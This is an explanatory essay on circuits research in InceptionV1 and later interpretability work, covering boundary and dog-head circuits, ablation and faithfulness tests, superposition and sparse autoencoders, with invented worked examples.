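| Fine top, smooth bottom | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

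The detector ignores texture that is the same on both sides, however strong it is. Rotating the map a quarter turn, so that the positive weights lie along the top, makes the neuron fire for the last row of the table instead of the first. In the equivariance article, Olah and colleagues showed that the real weights rotate this way across the family, so the same two ingredients can produce detectors for every direction.

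One upstream neuron, 181 of conv2d2, looked like an exception because it responds to a contrast between textures and already has some spatial structure. It might have been passing a direction on to 3a:70, in which case its weights should have formed a solid positive stripe down the middle of the map. Instead they followed the pattern of the high-frequency factor, with perhaps a slight positive bias overall, which is evidence against that explanation. The researchers suggested that 181 responds more strongly to fine textures, whatever else it does.

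### How boundary detectors use the result

Photographs often contain a sharp object against a blurred background, so a change in frequency is a good hint of an object boundary. Some neurons in the next layer, mixed3b, combine this hint with others. The vertical boundary detector 3b:345, for example, also takes input from neurons that detect edges, colour contrast and the ends of lines. Any one of these cues can be misleading. A painted stripe produces an edge in the middle of an object, and a brown dog in a brown field produces little colour contrast.

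3b:345 responds to a change of texture in either direction, so it has similar weights from high-low frequency detectors that face opposite ways, as long as both detect a change across a vertical line. The researchers displayed the weights to three other boundary detectors in the same way, grouped by orientation, and the weights within each group were again very similar.

Inhibition from high-low frequency detectors can be just as informative as excitation. These detectors excite neuron 3b:314, which detects a double boundary, at the angles where a boundary should be. They inhibit it at angles where a boundary would cut through what should be one continuous object, so the neuron responds more strongly when the texture doesn't change there.

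To find out how much of the family's output goes to boundary detectors, the researchers ranked the neurons in mixed3b by the overall size of the weights they receive from the family. Eight of the top twenty help to detect boundaries of some kind. Others detect bumps, hourglass shapes, or a texture surrounded by a different one. The researchers call boundary detection "by far the primary" use. Eight out of twenty seems weak support for "by far", although no other use comes up as often in the article. The ranking also measures only the size of weights, and the researchers didn't report what happens to the boundary detectors when the high-low frequency input is missing.

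### Does one surprise settle the matter?

The researchers argued that because they could understand a feature they had not expected, circuits research can't be limited to features that match people's intuitions. They had characterized the neurons with the usual tools, found an algorithm in the weights, and explained how later neurons used the feature. They also found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network, so the family wasn't unique to InceptionV1. Some neuroscientists told Olah and colleagues that animals might have such cells too.

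A researcher who could see only what he was looking for would not have found high-low frequency detectors, which answers the strong form of the worry. But the discovery is weaker evidence about neurons in general, because this feature can be described briefly in ordinary words. Photographers already had a term, bokeh, for the look of an out-of-focus background. A feature with no counterpart in human concepts would be much less likely to become the subject of an article, and some of the mixed3b neurons that researchers could not sort may detect such features. Olah and colleagues reported that there is "usually a simple explanation" behind neurons that seem mysterious at first. Their report deserves some weight because they had spent thousands of hours on the network, but it isn't a count of successes and failures.

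### Dog heads facing left and right

High-low frequency detectors are unexpected, but only three layers come before them. The circuit for dog heads tests the method in deeper layers. ImageNet includes around a hundred kinds of dog, so telling them apart is a large part of the classification task, and many neurons in InceptionV1 contribute to it. Among these, Olah and colleagues picked out a group that handles heads facing left and heads facing right. The group spans four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c, and includes 4b:409, whose description as a head detector Olah had questioned.

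Some of the tests used on curves are laborious this deep in the network, because drawing a dog's head from every angle requires a three-dimensional model, whereas an arc takes a line of code. Reading the weights is no harder than before, provided that the upstream neurons have been labeled reliably. Olah and colleagues therefore expected arguments based on circuits to matter more for these deeper features.

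In outline, the circuit works like this:

1. Separate neurons respond to features of left-facing and right-facing heads.
2. Over three layers, each side builds up its own, more complete version, such as a head attached to a neck. The two pathways are mirror images of each other.
3. At each step, neurons on one side inhibit their counterparts on the other side in the next layer.
4. Later neurons take positive input from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way.

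A neuron that detects a head with a neck is tuned to a head on one particular side. The spatial map of its weights from the head neurons is excitatory only on that side, and the map is flipped for the mirrored neuron.

The maps also differ where the pathways join. If the snout is to sit at the centre of the final neuron's window, the rest of a left-facing head must extend to the right, and the rest of a right-facing head to the left. Olah and colleagues found that the two regions of excitation do extend from the centre in different directions, which lets the snouts meet at the same point. Merely adding up evidence of dogs would not require this arrangement. The visualization of the final neuron shows a head with impossible geometry, roughly as expected from an image optimized to activate both pathways at once.

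#### Union over cases

Olah and colleagues called the pattern "unioning over cases". The network detects each case separately, then combines them in a neuron that responds to any of them. This final neuron is invariant to the direction of the head, meaning that its response stays roughly the same when the head faces the other way.

The Distill researchers saw an early instance of the pattern in the conv2d1 neurons that respond to an edge regardless of which side is darker. Boundary detectors treat the two directions of a frequency change in much the same way. Each of these neurons responds to several kinds of image, but the kinds are related, unlike the cat faces and car fronts that excite 4e:55.

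A plain union is a logical OR: it is true if either case is present, and also if both are. Mutual inhibition makes the dog-head circuit behave somewhat like an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one case is present. The arithmetic can be sketched with two pathways, L and R, that inhibit each other at half strength:

```
L′ = ReLU( L − 0.5·R )
R′ = ReLU( R − 0.5·L )
```

The same step can then repeat in the next layer, before a final neuron adds the two sides. The starting values below are invented.

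| Evidence in the image | L | R | Sum without inhibition | Sum after one step | Sum after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear left-facing head | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Left-facing head, some ambiguity | 10 | 4 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Equal evidence for both | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| No head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the ambiguous case, R falls from 4 to zero after one step, leaving only the response to a left-facing head. This is the sharpening of contrast that Olah and colleagues described. When the evidence is equal, the two sides weaken each other. Without inhibition, the final neuron would fire twice as strongly as for a clear head, but after two steps it fires half as strongly.

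The result is "XOR-like" rather than exactly XOR because 5 is not zero, and because the neurons represent degrees of evidence, not true and false. It needs the intermediate layers, since no single neuron can compute XOR from two inputs with one weighted sum and a ReLU. Suppressing the double case makes sense for dogs because one head can't face both ways, so strong evidence of both directions in the same place is probably wrong. Two dogs facing each other would give real evidence of both directions, but their heads would be in different places, and the weights apply to particular positions.

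#### The jumble that the network could have used

A much simpler design would also recognize heads facing either way. A neuron could have positive weights from detectors of eyes, fur and snouts at every position in its filter, and fire whenever enough of them were active. It would be invariant to the head's direction because its response wouldn't depend on where the features were, but it would also fire for a head that had been cut up and rearranged.

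This is roughly the kind of network sceptics had in mind when they argued that image classifiers mostly count local patches. Olah and colleagues were "somewhat surprised" that training produced the more elaborate design. If their reading of the weights is right, at least some neurons in an ordinary classifier depend on how the parts of an object fit together.

According to a footnote in the essay, the parts of a head also influence the later head detectors through more direct pathways that bypass the left and right neurons. The circuit diagram omits these pathways, and the essay doesn't estimate their strength. The final neuron could therefore be partly combining the two poses and partly detecting head parts in any arrangement. If the direct pathways supply most of its input on real photographs, the left and right pathways would explain much less of what it does.

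Removing the weights from the left-facing pathway to the final neuron would help distinguish the two accounts. If the union account is right, the neuron should lose most of its response to left-facing heads and keep its response to right-facing ones. If direct pathways dominate, both responses should change little. Removing only the inhibition between the pathways should barely change the response to a head that clearly faces one way, but raise the response to images with evidence for both directions.

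#### The follow-up that did not appear

In March 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that they planned to do something like this in a future article, editing the weights to test their theory of the circuit. None of the nine articles on Distill's contents page for the series is about the dog-head circuit. The closest is a short example in the equivariance article from December 2020, which shows the left-facing and right-facing neurons feeding a pose-invariant one through flipped weights. The example shows the final step of the wiring again but doesn't involve any editing.

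Distill suspended publication in July 2021, citing burnout among its volunteer editors (Distill, 2021). Existing series could still add articles, so a follow-up remained possible, but the suspension probably made one less likely. No weight-editing test of this circuit seems to have appeared elsewhere either.

Some later work fits the explanation but doesn't test it. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) used small auxiliary networks to break the activations of individual branches into features, each active on relatively few images. It reports a progression from mixed4b to mixed4e, starting with animal parts in specific positions, then animal parts in general, and then specific animals. A union over cases would produce the first part of that progression, but so would a network that gradually became less sensitive to the parts' positions. The missing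 experiment was supposed to help exclude that alternative.

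## Testing whether the proposed explanation is right

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve detectors do detect curves, and three of these depend on the weights. First, researchers can read a curve-detection algorithm in the weights and see no sign there that anything else makes the neurons fire. Second, later neurons use the detectors' output as one would expect if they detect curves. Third, a copy with weights set by hand responds much like the originals.

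Each of these arguments could have failed. The large weights might have formed no pattern, later neurons might not have used the orientation of the curves, or the hand-built copy might have detected nothing. The arguments also address a limit of testing with images. A neuron that responds to curves in every photograph tried so far might respond to something else in the next one, but that response would also have to come through the weights, which can be examined directly.

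All three show that the large weights could detect curves, but none involves changing the original network. To show that the neuron's activity depends on those weights, researchers have to alter them and see whether the activity changes.

### Predicting what an edit will do

Olah and colleagues called claims about circuits "very much falsifiable". By their standard, understanding a circuit means being able to predict the effect of editing it. Other researchers want benchmarks that score interpretability methods, or user studies that measure whether explanations help people. Both mainly measure whether a method is useful, whereas an edit tests whether a particular statement about a network is true. The drawback is that a claim about a dozen neurons covers very little of what a network does. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could eventually break down statements about a whole model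 into statements about circuits.

Cutting the strongest inputs to 3b:379 is a weak test of the curve algorithm, because nearly any explanation of the neuron would predict that its activation will change. A much more specific test is to rotate the maps of the large weights by 90 degrees and replace each early curve detector with the one that faces 90 degrees further round. If the curve algorithm is right, the neuron should then prefer curves 90 degrees from its old orientation. If its preference came mostly from the many small weights, which this edit leaves alone, it should still respond most strongly to curves at roughly the old orientation.

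*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a falsifiable claim for debugging a model needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention, and clear criteria for success or failure. The rotation test does fairly well by this standard, since it concerns one neuron and fails if the peak isn't at the predicted angle. The weight-editing test that Olah and colleagues planned for the dog-head circuit could have been just as specific.

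Editing a single connection in InceptionV1 is difficult because many pairs of neurons share the same bottleneck channels, so changing one stored weight changes many expanded weights at once. A researcher can instead calculate the connection's contribution on an image and subtract it from the target neuron's total. This is still approximate, because removing one input can change which bottleneck channels are above zero.

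### What to put in place of a neuron

The commonest intervention is ablation, in which a researcher removes a neuron or a connection and records what changes. Ablating a neuron in a convolutional layer usually means changing its whole grid of activations. Later layers still expect a number at every position, so the researcher has to put something there:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
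- Mean ablation uses the neuron's average over many images.
- Resample ablation uses the activation from another image.

The results can differ, as in this invented example. A target neuron has a bias of −6 and a weight of +1 from each of two upstream neurons, A and B. A is an early curve detector that fires at 10 on the test image and is silent on most others, so its average activation is 1. B fires at about 8 on every image. With nothing ablated, the target's activation is 10 + 8 − 6 = 12.

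| Replacement value | Target after ablating A | Target after ablating B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 4 |
| Mean (A = 1, B = 8) | 3 | 12 |
| Another image, no curve (A = 0, B = 7) | 2 | 11 |
| Another image, similar curve (A = 9, B = 8) | 11 | 12 |

B's activation stays steady whether or not there is a curve, so it acts as part of the target's bias. Zeroing B removes two thirds of the response, which makes B look almost as important as A, but it also puts the target in a state that no image produces.

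Mean ablation avoids this mistake for B, but the average can also be an unnatural value. A neuron that is always at either 0 or 20 can average 10, a value it never takes. Averaging over images also spreads the activation across the grid, so a detector that normally fires in one place fires weakly everywhere.

Resample ablation uses activations that a real image produced, but the result depends on what that image contains. If the other image has a similar curve, ablating A will seem to have almost no effect. If it has an opposing curve, the replacement may add inhibition and cause a larger drop than losing A alone would. Researchers can average over many replacement images, or choose one that differs from the original only in the property they care about. But a closely matched pair tests only what differs between the two images. A neuron that responds identically to both will seem irrelevant,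 even if the circuit couldn't work without it.

The choice of ablation can decide the result. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared the three kinds on circuits in language models. In a model with 410 million parameters, adding a group of connections to a partial circuit raised its accuracy by 45 percentage points with resample ablation, 36 with mean ablation, and 0.1 with zero ablation. Zero ablation had pushed the larger models' accuracy close to chance, which left little for the extra connections to improve.

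### Sufficiency, necessity and faithfulness

To run a circuit alone, researchers ablate everything outside it. Bayat Makou and colleagues used four standard measures, of which the simplest is size, the share of the network's connections that the circuit contains. For an image classifier, the other three amount to:

```
sufficiency  = accuracy with only the circuit intact
necessity    = accuracy with everything except the circuit intact
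faithfulness = average over images of
               Σ_k  p_full(k) · log( p_full(k) / p_circuit(k) )
```

A circuit is sufficient if the first figure is high and necessary if the second is low. In the third, p_full(k) is the probability that the full network assigns to category *k*, and p_circuit(k) is the probability that the circuit alone assigns to it. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and rises as they move apart, so a lower score means a more faithful circuit.

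Here are three invented circuits, tested on a photograph of a dog.

| | Dog | Cat | Car | Right answer? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | yes | 0 |
| Circuit 1 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | yes | 0.01 |
| Circuit 2 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes | 0.59 |
| Circuit 3 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | no | 0.28 |

Circuit 2 gets the answer right, but it is the least faithful of the three. It is more confident than the full network because it omits the parts of the network that lower its confidence in that answer. A measure of accuracy alone would rank it equal to circuit 1 and above circuit 3. A circuit with a good average score may also fail badly on particular inputs.

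If a circuit is meant to explain one neuron, researchers can compare that neuron's activations instead of the category probabilities. For 3b:379, they would keep only the large weights from early curve and line detectors, run the network on ordinary photographs, and check how closely the neuron's activations match the originals. This would help show how much the small weights contribute, which Voss and colleagues left open.

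Researchers need to report a circuit's size alongside its other scores because the whole network is always sufficient, necessary and perfectly faithful. The scores also depend on which connections stay intact. Researchers often keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the circuit diagram omits, so a published diagram with few connections can get a high score that depends mostly on connections it doesn't show. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the selected connections, the accuracy of one set of small circuits fell by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

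### Qualitative and selected evidence

Much of the published evidence for circuits consists of pictures that the researchers chose. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that this is a weakness of interpretability research in general and cited Olah and colleagues among the examples. A vivid picture can make readers feel that they understand a network even if the picture is inaccurate. Researchers who inspect pictures by eye can also easily pick striking cases, even unintentionally, and see in them what they already believe.

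The researcher Ferenc Huszár gave an example of how visualizing a neuron can mislead. A neuron might respond to images of random noise, like the static on an old television. A method that searches for the neuron's "optimal" input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that excite it. The square would be the correct solution to the optimization problem but would give the wrong idea of what the neuron responds to.

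Leavitt and Morcos accepted that a claim to have found a neuron with some property is falsifiable, but considered it weak because the neuron might make no difference to the network. They used curve neurons to show how to strengthen such a claim with predictions that experiments could contradict. If the network needs neurons that are selective for curves, removing them should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing more selective neurons should reduce it further. If the network relies more on curve features spread over several neurons, removing the corresponding direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

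Olah and colleagues had anticipated the complaint that their work was too qualitative. They replied that the discovery of cells was also qualitative, and that microscopes had languished for around fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through one. They also thought that their seven arguments together met neuroscience's standards of evidence.

The comparison with microscopes is a fair defence of publishing qualitative discoveries, but it doesn't address the complaint about selection. The detailed work on 3b:379, which included blind labelling across the whole range of activations, is a better answer. The catalogue of early neurons also lets readers look for counterexamples themselves. But most of the other neurons in the catalogue received far less attention, so the complaint is stronger against the general claim that most neurons are understandable than against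 the account of curve detectors.

### Do interpretable neurons matter more?

Even a correct explanation of a neuron might describe something the network doesn't need. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) described how they and two colleagues deleted neurons from image classifiers, one at a time and in groups, and measured the loss of performance. Neurons that responded only to one kind of image, such as images of cats, were no more important than neurons that responded to a confusing mixture of images. They concluded that researchers should look beyond the neurons that are easiest to interpret.

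Leavitt and Morcos report that another group later confirmed the finding for single neurons, but that selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when the group deleted many neurons together. Redundancy is the likely reason for the difference. Suppose an image classifier answers "wheel" whenever its evidence for a wheel exceeds 4, and two neurons each supply 5. Deleting either one leaves 5, so the answer doesn't change and each neuron looks unnecessary. Deleting both leaves 0, so the classifier no longer answers "wheel". Morcos and Barrett also found that networks that generalize well to new images withstand deletions better than networks that have memorized their training images. Deleting single neurons may therefore be least informative in networks that generalize well, which are the ones most people want to understand.

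Leavitt and Morcos pointed out another limit of ablation. Training adjusts all of a network's weights with the neuron in place, so the damage from deleting it doesn't show whether the network needed to learn such a neuron in the first place. They had already tested this by training networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to particular categories. These networks did about as well without such neurons, and sometimes better.

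This is good evidence against treating category-selective neurons as central to understanding how a network works. It applies less to curve detectors, because "selective" here means responding to some image categories much more than others. Curves occur in clocks, cups and car tyres, so a perfect curve detector could score low on this measure and count as one of the confusing neurons. The results also concern how much a neuron matters, while Olah and colleagues mostly made claims about what neurons do and how. But anyone who wants to use circuits to explain a network's decisions has to show both that the explanation is correct and that the circuit matters.

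### Different circuits can pass the same test

Redundancy also means that several different circuits might pass the tests for sufficiency and necessity. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. These circuits consist mostly of attention heads, which move information between words, so their components differ much from the neurons of InceptionV1. But the study is unusually thorough in examining what the standard tests can establish.

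The models had to copy a word. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model should then produce the target. For the ablations, the researchers used activations from a prompt in which random words replaced the repeated five. They drew the words from four bands, grouped by how often they occur in the training text, and used a mixed set as a control. For every model and band, they generated three sets of prompts and ran an automatic search on each, which produced 75 circuits.

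These circuits were good by the usual standards. In the four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to less than half a percent, and every circuit did better than 100 random ones of the same size.

Yet the circuits differed, even when they came from the same model and the same band of words. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number found in either. For pairs from the same band, the average overlap was 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. Pairs from different bands overlapped slightly less, which might suggest that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

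Further tests gave little support to that idea. Connections found only in one band's circuit improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, swapping internal activations between prompts from different bands worked about as well as swapping them within a band, with a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points. The researchers called the apparent difference between circuits "phantom specialization". They think the search picks one of many circuits that do the same job, and small differences in the prompts affect which one it picks.

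To check whether these tests were sensitive enough to find a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required recalling a memorized answer. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.211, and components specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

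The copying circuits weren't completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attributed the gap to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and included most of the others' connections. That is plausible, but a circuit can still pass a test on the prompts used to find it and do noticeably worse on others. The researchers recommended running the search several times and keeping the connections that recur. In the four larger models, the connections found for at least three of the five kinds of prompt performed almost as well as the full circuits.

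Hand-traced vision circuits are less exposed to this problem, because researchers start from all the weights that lead into one neuron rather than searching for a set of connections that preserves an output. Two people might draw the boundary of the curve circuit in different places, but they would find the same large weights from the same early detectors. The problem returns when researchers claim that a circuit is the way the network recognizes something, as with dog heads, which the network might recognize largely through more direct pathways.

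### Circuits that survive a change of images

An automatic search for an image classifier's circuit for a category can find a different circuit when someone swaps a few photographs used in the search. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) tried to keep only the parts that don't depend on the choice of photographs. Their circuits are sets of neurons that support one category, such as "African crocodile", and all the connections between those neurons. The researchers make no claim about the algorithm the neurons carry out.

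For their main vision experiments, they took 50 photographs from each of 100 ImageNet categories and a classifier called ResNet-101. The procedure for one category has four steps:

1. Delete each photograph with a probability of 60%, which leaves about 20.
2. Run an ordinary search for a circuit on the photographs that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with different random deletions.
4. Keep a neuron only if the results show, with high statistical confidence, that the search would select it more than 95% of the time.

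The procedure rejects neurons that the search almost never selects. It also leaves out those in between, on which it makes no decision.

The random deletions are what make a guarantee possible. Suppose someone replaces one photograph. In 60% of the runs the procedure would have deleted it anyway, so the replacement makes no difference there. A neuron's selection rate can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from 95% to 55%, and most runs would still select it. If someone replaces two photographs, only 36% of the runs are certain to be unaffected, and the rate could fall to 31%. In general, with a deletion probability *p* and a threshold τ, the number of changes that the guarantee covers is

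```
r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p),   rounded down
```

For τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6 this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed photograph out of 50. With 1,000 photographs per category, the guarantee could cover up to 59 changes, and Anani and colleagues' circuits still outperformed the ordinary ones.

The stated guarantee that the circuit remains unchanged is slightly stronger than the proof supports. The proof shows that a majority of runs would still select each neuron, but a neuron whose selection rate fell to 55% would miss the 95% threshold if someone repeated the whole procedure on the altered photographs.

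To test the circuits, they set all other neurons in the chosen layers to zero and measured accuracy. These are the best results over a range of circuit sizes:

| Test photographs | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Neurons kept, ordinary | Neurons kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| Blurred (ImageNet-C) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
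| Unusual settings and poses (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| Chosen to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |

The certified circuits were smaller and more accurate in every row, but the size of the improvement depends on how the underlying search ranks neurons. When the search ranked neurons by activation instead of relevance to the category, the certified circuits reached only 36% accuracy on ImageNet-A, compared with 20% for ordinary ones. For a vision transformer, the two kinds of circuit differed by at most about two percentage points.

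Part of the network surprisingly scores 94% where the whole network scores 7%. This is probably partly because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on photographs of its own category. A circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodile photographs. Removing the neurons that support other categories pushes the network towards always giving that answer, and testing the crocodile circuit on photographs of other animals would show how often it wrongly does so. Whatever the cause, a circuit isn't faithful to the network on photographs that the circuit gets right and the network gets wrong.

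Anani and colleagues took the results as a sign that certification removes spurious cues. For the category "digital watch", the neurons they kept respond to watch faces and dials, while many of those they left out respond to hands and wrists. But if the full network uses wrists as evidence for watches, the certified circuit describes a better watch detector than the one in the network.

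## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Tracing a neuron back through its weights works best when each upstream neuron responds to one thing, but often an upstream neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Neuron 4e:55, for example, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its feature visualizations show distinct things: a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Olah and colleagues therefore rejected the explanation that it detects something the three have in common, such as pairs of round, shiny shapes.

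Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret. Suppose neuron A responds to five unrelated things, neuron B responds to five others, and the weight from A to B is +0.8. When A fires at 10, it adds 8 to B's total, whichever of the five things activated A. The one weight therefore represents 5 × 5 = 25 connections. Perhaps only one of them, such as the connection from cat legs to cat faces, is useful to the network, and other weights cancel the rest. A researcher can't tell which one is useful from the weight alone, and a path through three such neurons has 125 combinations.

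### Cars among the dog detectors

A circuit for cars suggests how such neurons arise. Mixed4c contains a clean car detector, which is excited by windows in the upper part of its filter and wheels in the lower part. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than building a better car detector from this one, as one would expect.

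The network had already separated cars from everything else before it mixed them with dogs, so the mixed neurons don't reflect a failure to tell the two apart. Olah and colleagues called this mixing superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines superposition as representing more features than a layer has dimensions, which for InceptionV1 means more features than neurons.

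Here is an invented layer with two neurons and three features. Neuron 1 fires for terriers, neuron 2 fires for spaniels, and a car makes both fire. The next layer recovers the three features like this:

```
terrier = ReLU( n₁ − n₂ )
spaniel = ReLU( n₂ − n₁ )
car     = ReLU( n₁ + n₂ − 10 )
```

| In the image | n₁ | n₂ | Terrier | Spaniel | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
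| Spaniel | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Car | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Terrier and car | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Terrier and spaniel | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Two neurons can represent three features when only one of them appears in the image at a time. When a terrier and a car appear together, the car reading is twice what it should be, and the activations are the same as those for a strong terrier signal with a weaker spaniel signal. A terrier and a spaniel together produce the same activations as a car, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases. A dog looking out of a car window would cause similar errors, so superposition depends on the features rarely appearing together in the same part of an image.

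A real layer has room for more features. A space with *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. If the network spreads a car feature evenly over 25 dog neurons, each with a share of 0.2, a single dog neuron firing at 10 adds only 2 to the car reading, which a negative bias can remove.

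How rare do the features have to be? Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which a single number *h* stores two independent features. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0:

```
h = f₁ − f₂
estimate of f₁ = ReLU(h)        estimate of f₂ = ReLU(−h)
```

The estimates are wrong only when both features are present and cancel, so the expected squared error, summed over the two features, is 2*p*². Storing one feature and always guessing 0 for the other gives an error of *p*. If each feature is present 5% of the time, the error is 0.005 with superposition and 0.05 with one feature dropped. The two errors are equal when each feature is present 50% of the time. The ReLU is essential because the best linear estimate misses half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

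Networks can learn such arrangements through training. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The researchers hypothesized from such results that real networks noisily simulate larger networks with few active neurons, but they considered it very unclear how far a toy model generalizes.

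A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored along the axes of two neurons. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and rotating them back loses nothing. Elhage and colleagues argue that the ReLU in layers like InceptionV1's favours features that line up with neurons, because it acts on each neuron separately. That makes superposition a likelier explanation than rotation for 4e:55. The car circuit also suggests superposition, but Olah and colleagues described its wiring without measuring how accurately later layers recover the car or the dogs.

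### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

A cat's face and a car's front presumably activate 4e:55 through different upstream neurons. If so, attribution should show which of them was responsible on a given photograph. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, turned this idea into an automatic method for dividing a neuron into several "virtual" ones:

1. Find the 100 images that activate the neuron most strongly.
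2. On each image, calculate the contribution of every neuron in the layer below.
3. Sort the 100 lists of contributions into groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar lists together.
4. Treat each group as a virtual neuron, and assign any new image to the group whose average list is closest.

They applied it to a late layer in each of three ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet. It separated one neuron's responses into hairy dogs and mazes, and another's into lipsticks and boars. They compared the method with an earlier one that groups images by the activations of the neuron's whole layer. To measure how similar the images in each group were, they used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Grouping by contributions gave more coherent groups, probably because a layer's activations reflect everything in the photograph. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation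 on the horizon, but its layer's activations also varied with aeroplanes and boats, which were irrelevant to that neuron.

Dreyer and colleagues acknowledged that they had used networks to judge interpretability instead of asking people. Researchers also have to choose the number of groups. Dreyer and colleagues mostly used two, and k-means will divide a neuron into two groups even if it has only one meaning. Some neurons in their sample seemed to have only one, such as coral structure.

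PURE has a more basic limit. In the car circuit, it might find a virtual car neuron inside each of the dog detectors, but the researcher would still have to work out that these are parts of one feature. Combining them requires a method that looks for directions across the whole layer.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of a larger network. It rewrites them as a sum of a few features from a dictionary that contains more features than the layer has neurons. It works as follows:

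1. Run the original network on an image and record the layer's activations at one position as a vector **x**.
2. Compute an activation for each dictionary feature, using a weighted sum and a ReLU. This part is the encoder.
3. Multiply each feature's activation by the feature's direction in the layer, and add up the results. This part, the decoder, produces a reconstruction of **x**.
4. Adjust the autoencoder's weights to make the reconstruction more accurate and the feature activations smaller.
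5. Repeat over many images, then study the features as if they were neurons.

In symbols, with f_i for the activation of feature *i* and **d**_i for its direction:

```
f = ReLU( W · (x − b) + c )
x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i · d_i
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_i f_i
```

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, a dictionary larger than the layer could reconstruct the same activations in many ways. In the two-neuron example, suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for terriers, (0, 1) for spaniels and (0.71, 0.71) for cars. The activations (10, 10) equal 10 times the terrier direction plus 10 times the spaniel direction, and these coefficients sum to 20. They also equal 14.1 times the car direction. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has the smaller penalty, so training leads to it. This is the right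 result if cars are more common than terriers next to spaniels.

The penalty makes every feature activation a little too small. If λ is 2, the best value for the car feature is 13.1 instead of 14.1. Some newer versions, called TopK, avoid the penalty by keeping only the *K* largest activations and setting the rest to zero. Either way, someone has to choose how sparse the result should be, and the layer's activations don't determine that choice.

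### The missing curve detectors

Polysemantic neurons had hindered the original work on InceptionV1, so the network was an obvious place to try sparse autoencoders. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained them on the five early layers that the Distill group had catalogued. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as there were neurons. Gorton sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image, favouring positions with large activations because most positions, such as those in the background, produce small ones. Training processed 5 billion activations in total. In mixed3a and mixed3b, each autoencoder covered only one branch of the module.

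Some neurons that nobody had been able to classify contribute to clearer features. The autoencoder broke down one of these, neuron 44 of conv2d1, into detectors of brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. It also split neuron 376 of mixed3b, which responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and a detector of fur boundaries at the same orientation. Gorton checked the features with visualizations and with photographs from ten levels of activation.

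The curve detectors allowed a sharper test because the ten known neurons leave gaps in the circle of orientations. Gorton drew synthetic curves like the Distill group's and found features that closely match the known neurons and others that fill several of the gaps.

This is evidence for superposition because an autoencoder receives only the layer's activations, so a feature that responds where the ten curve neurons do not must depend on other neurons. Some of these are probably the "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations. Gorton found that one of them decomposed mainly into a curve feature for each orientation and another double curve feature.

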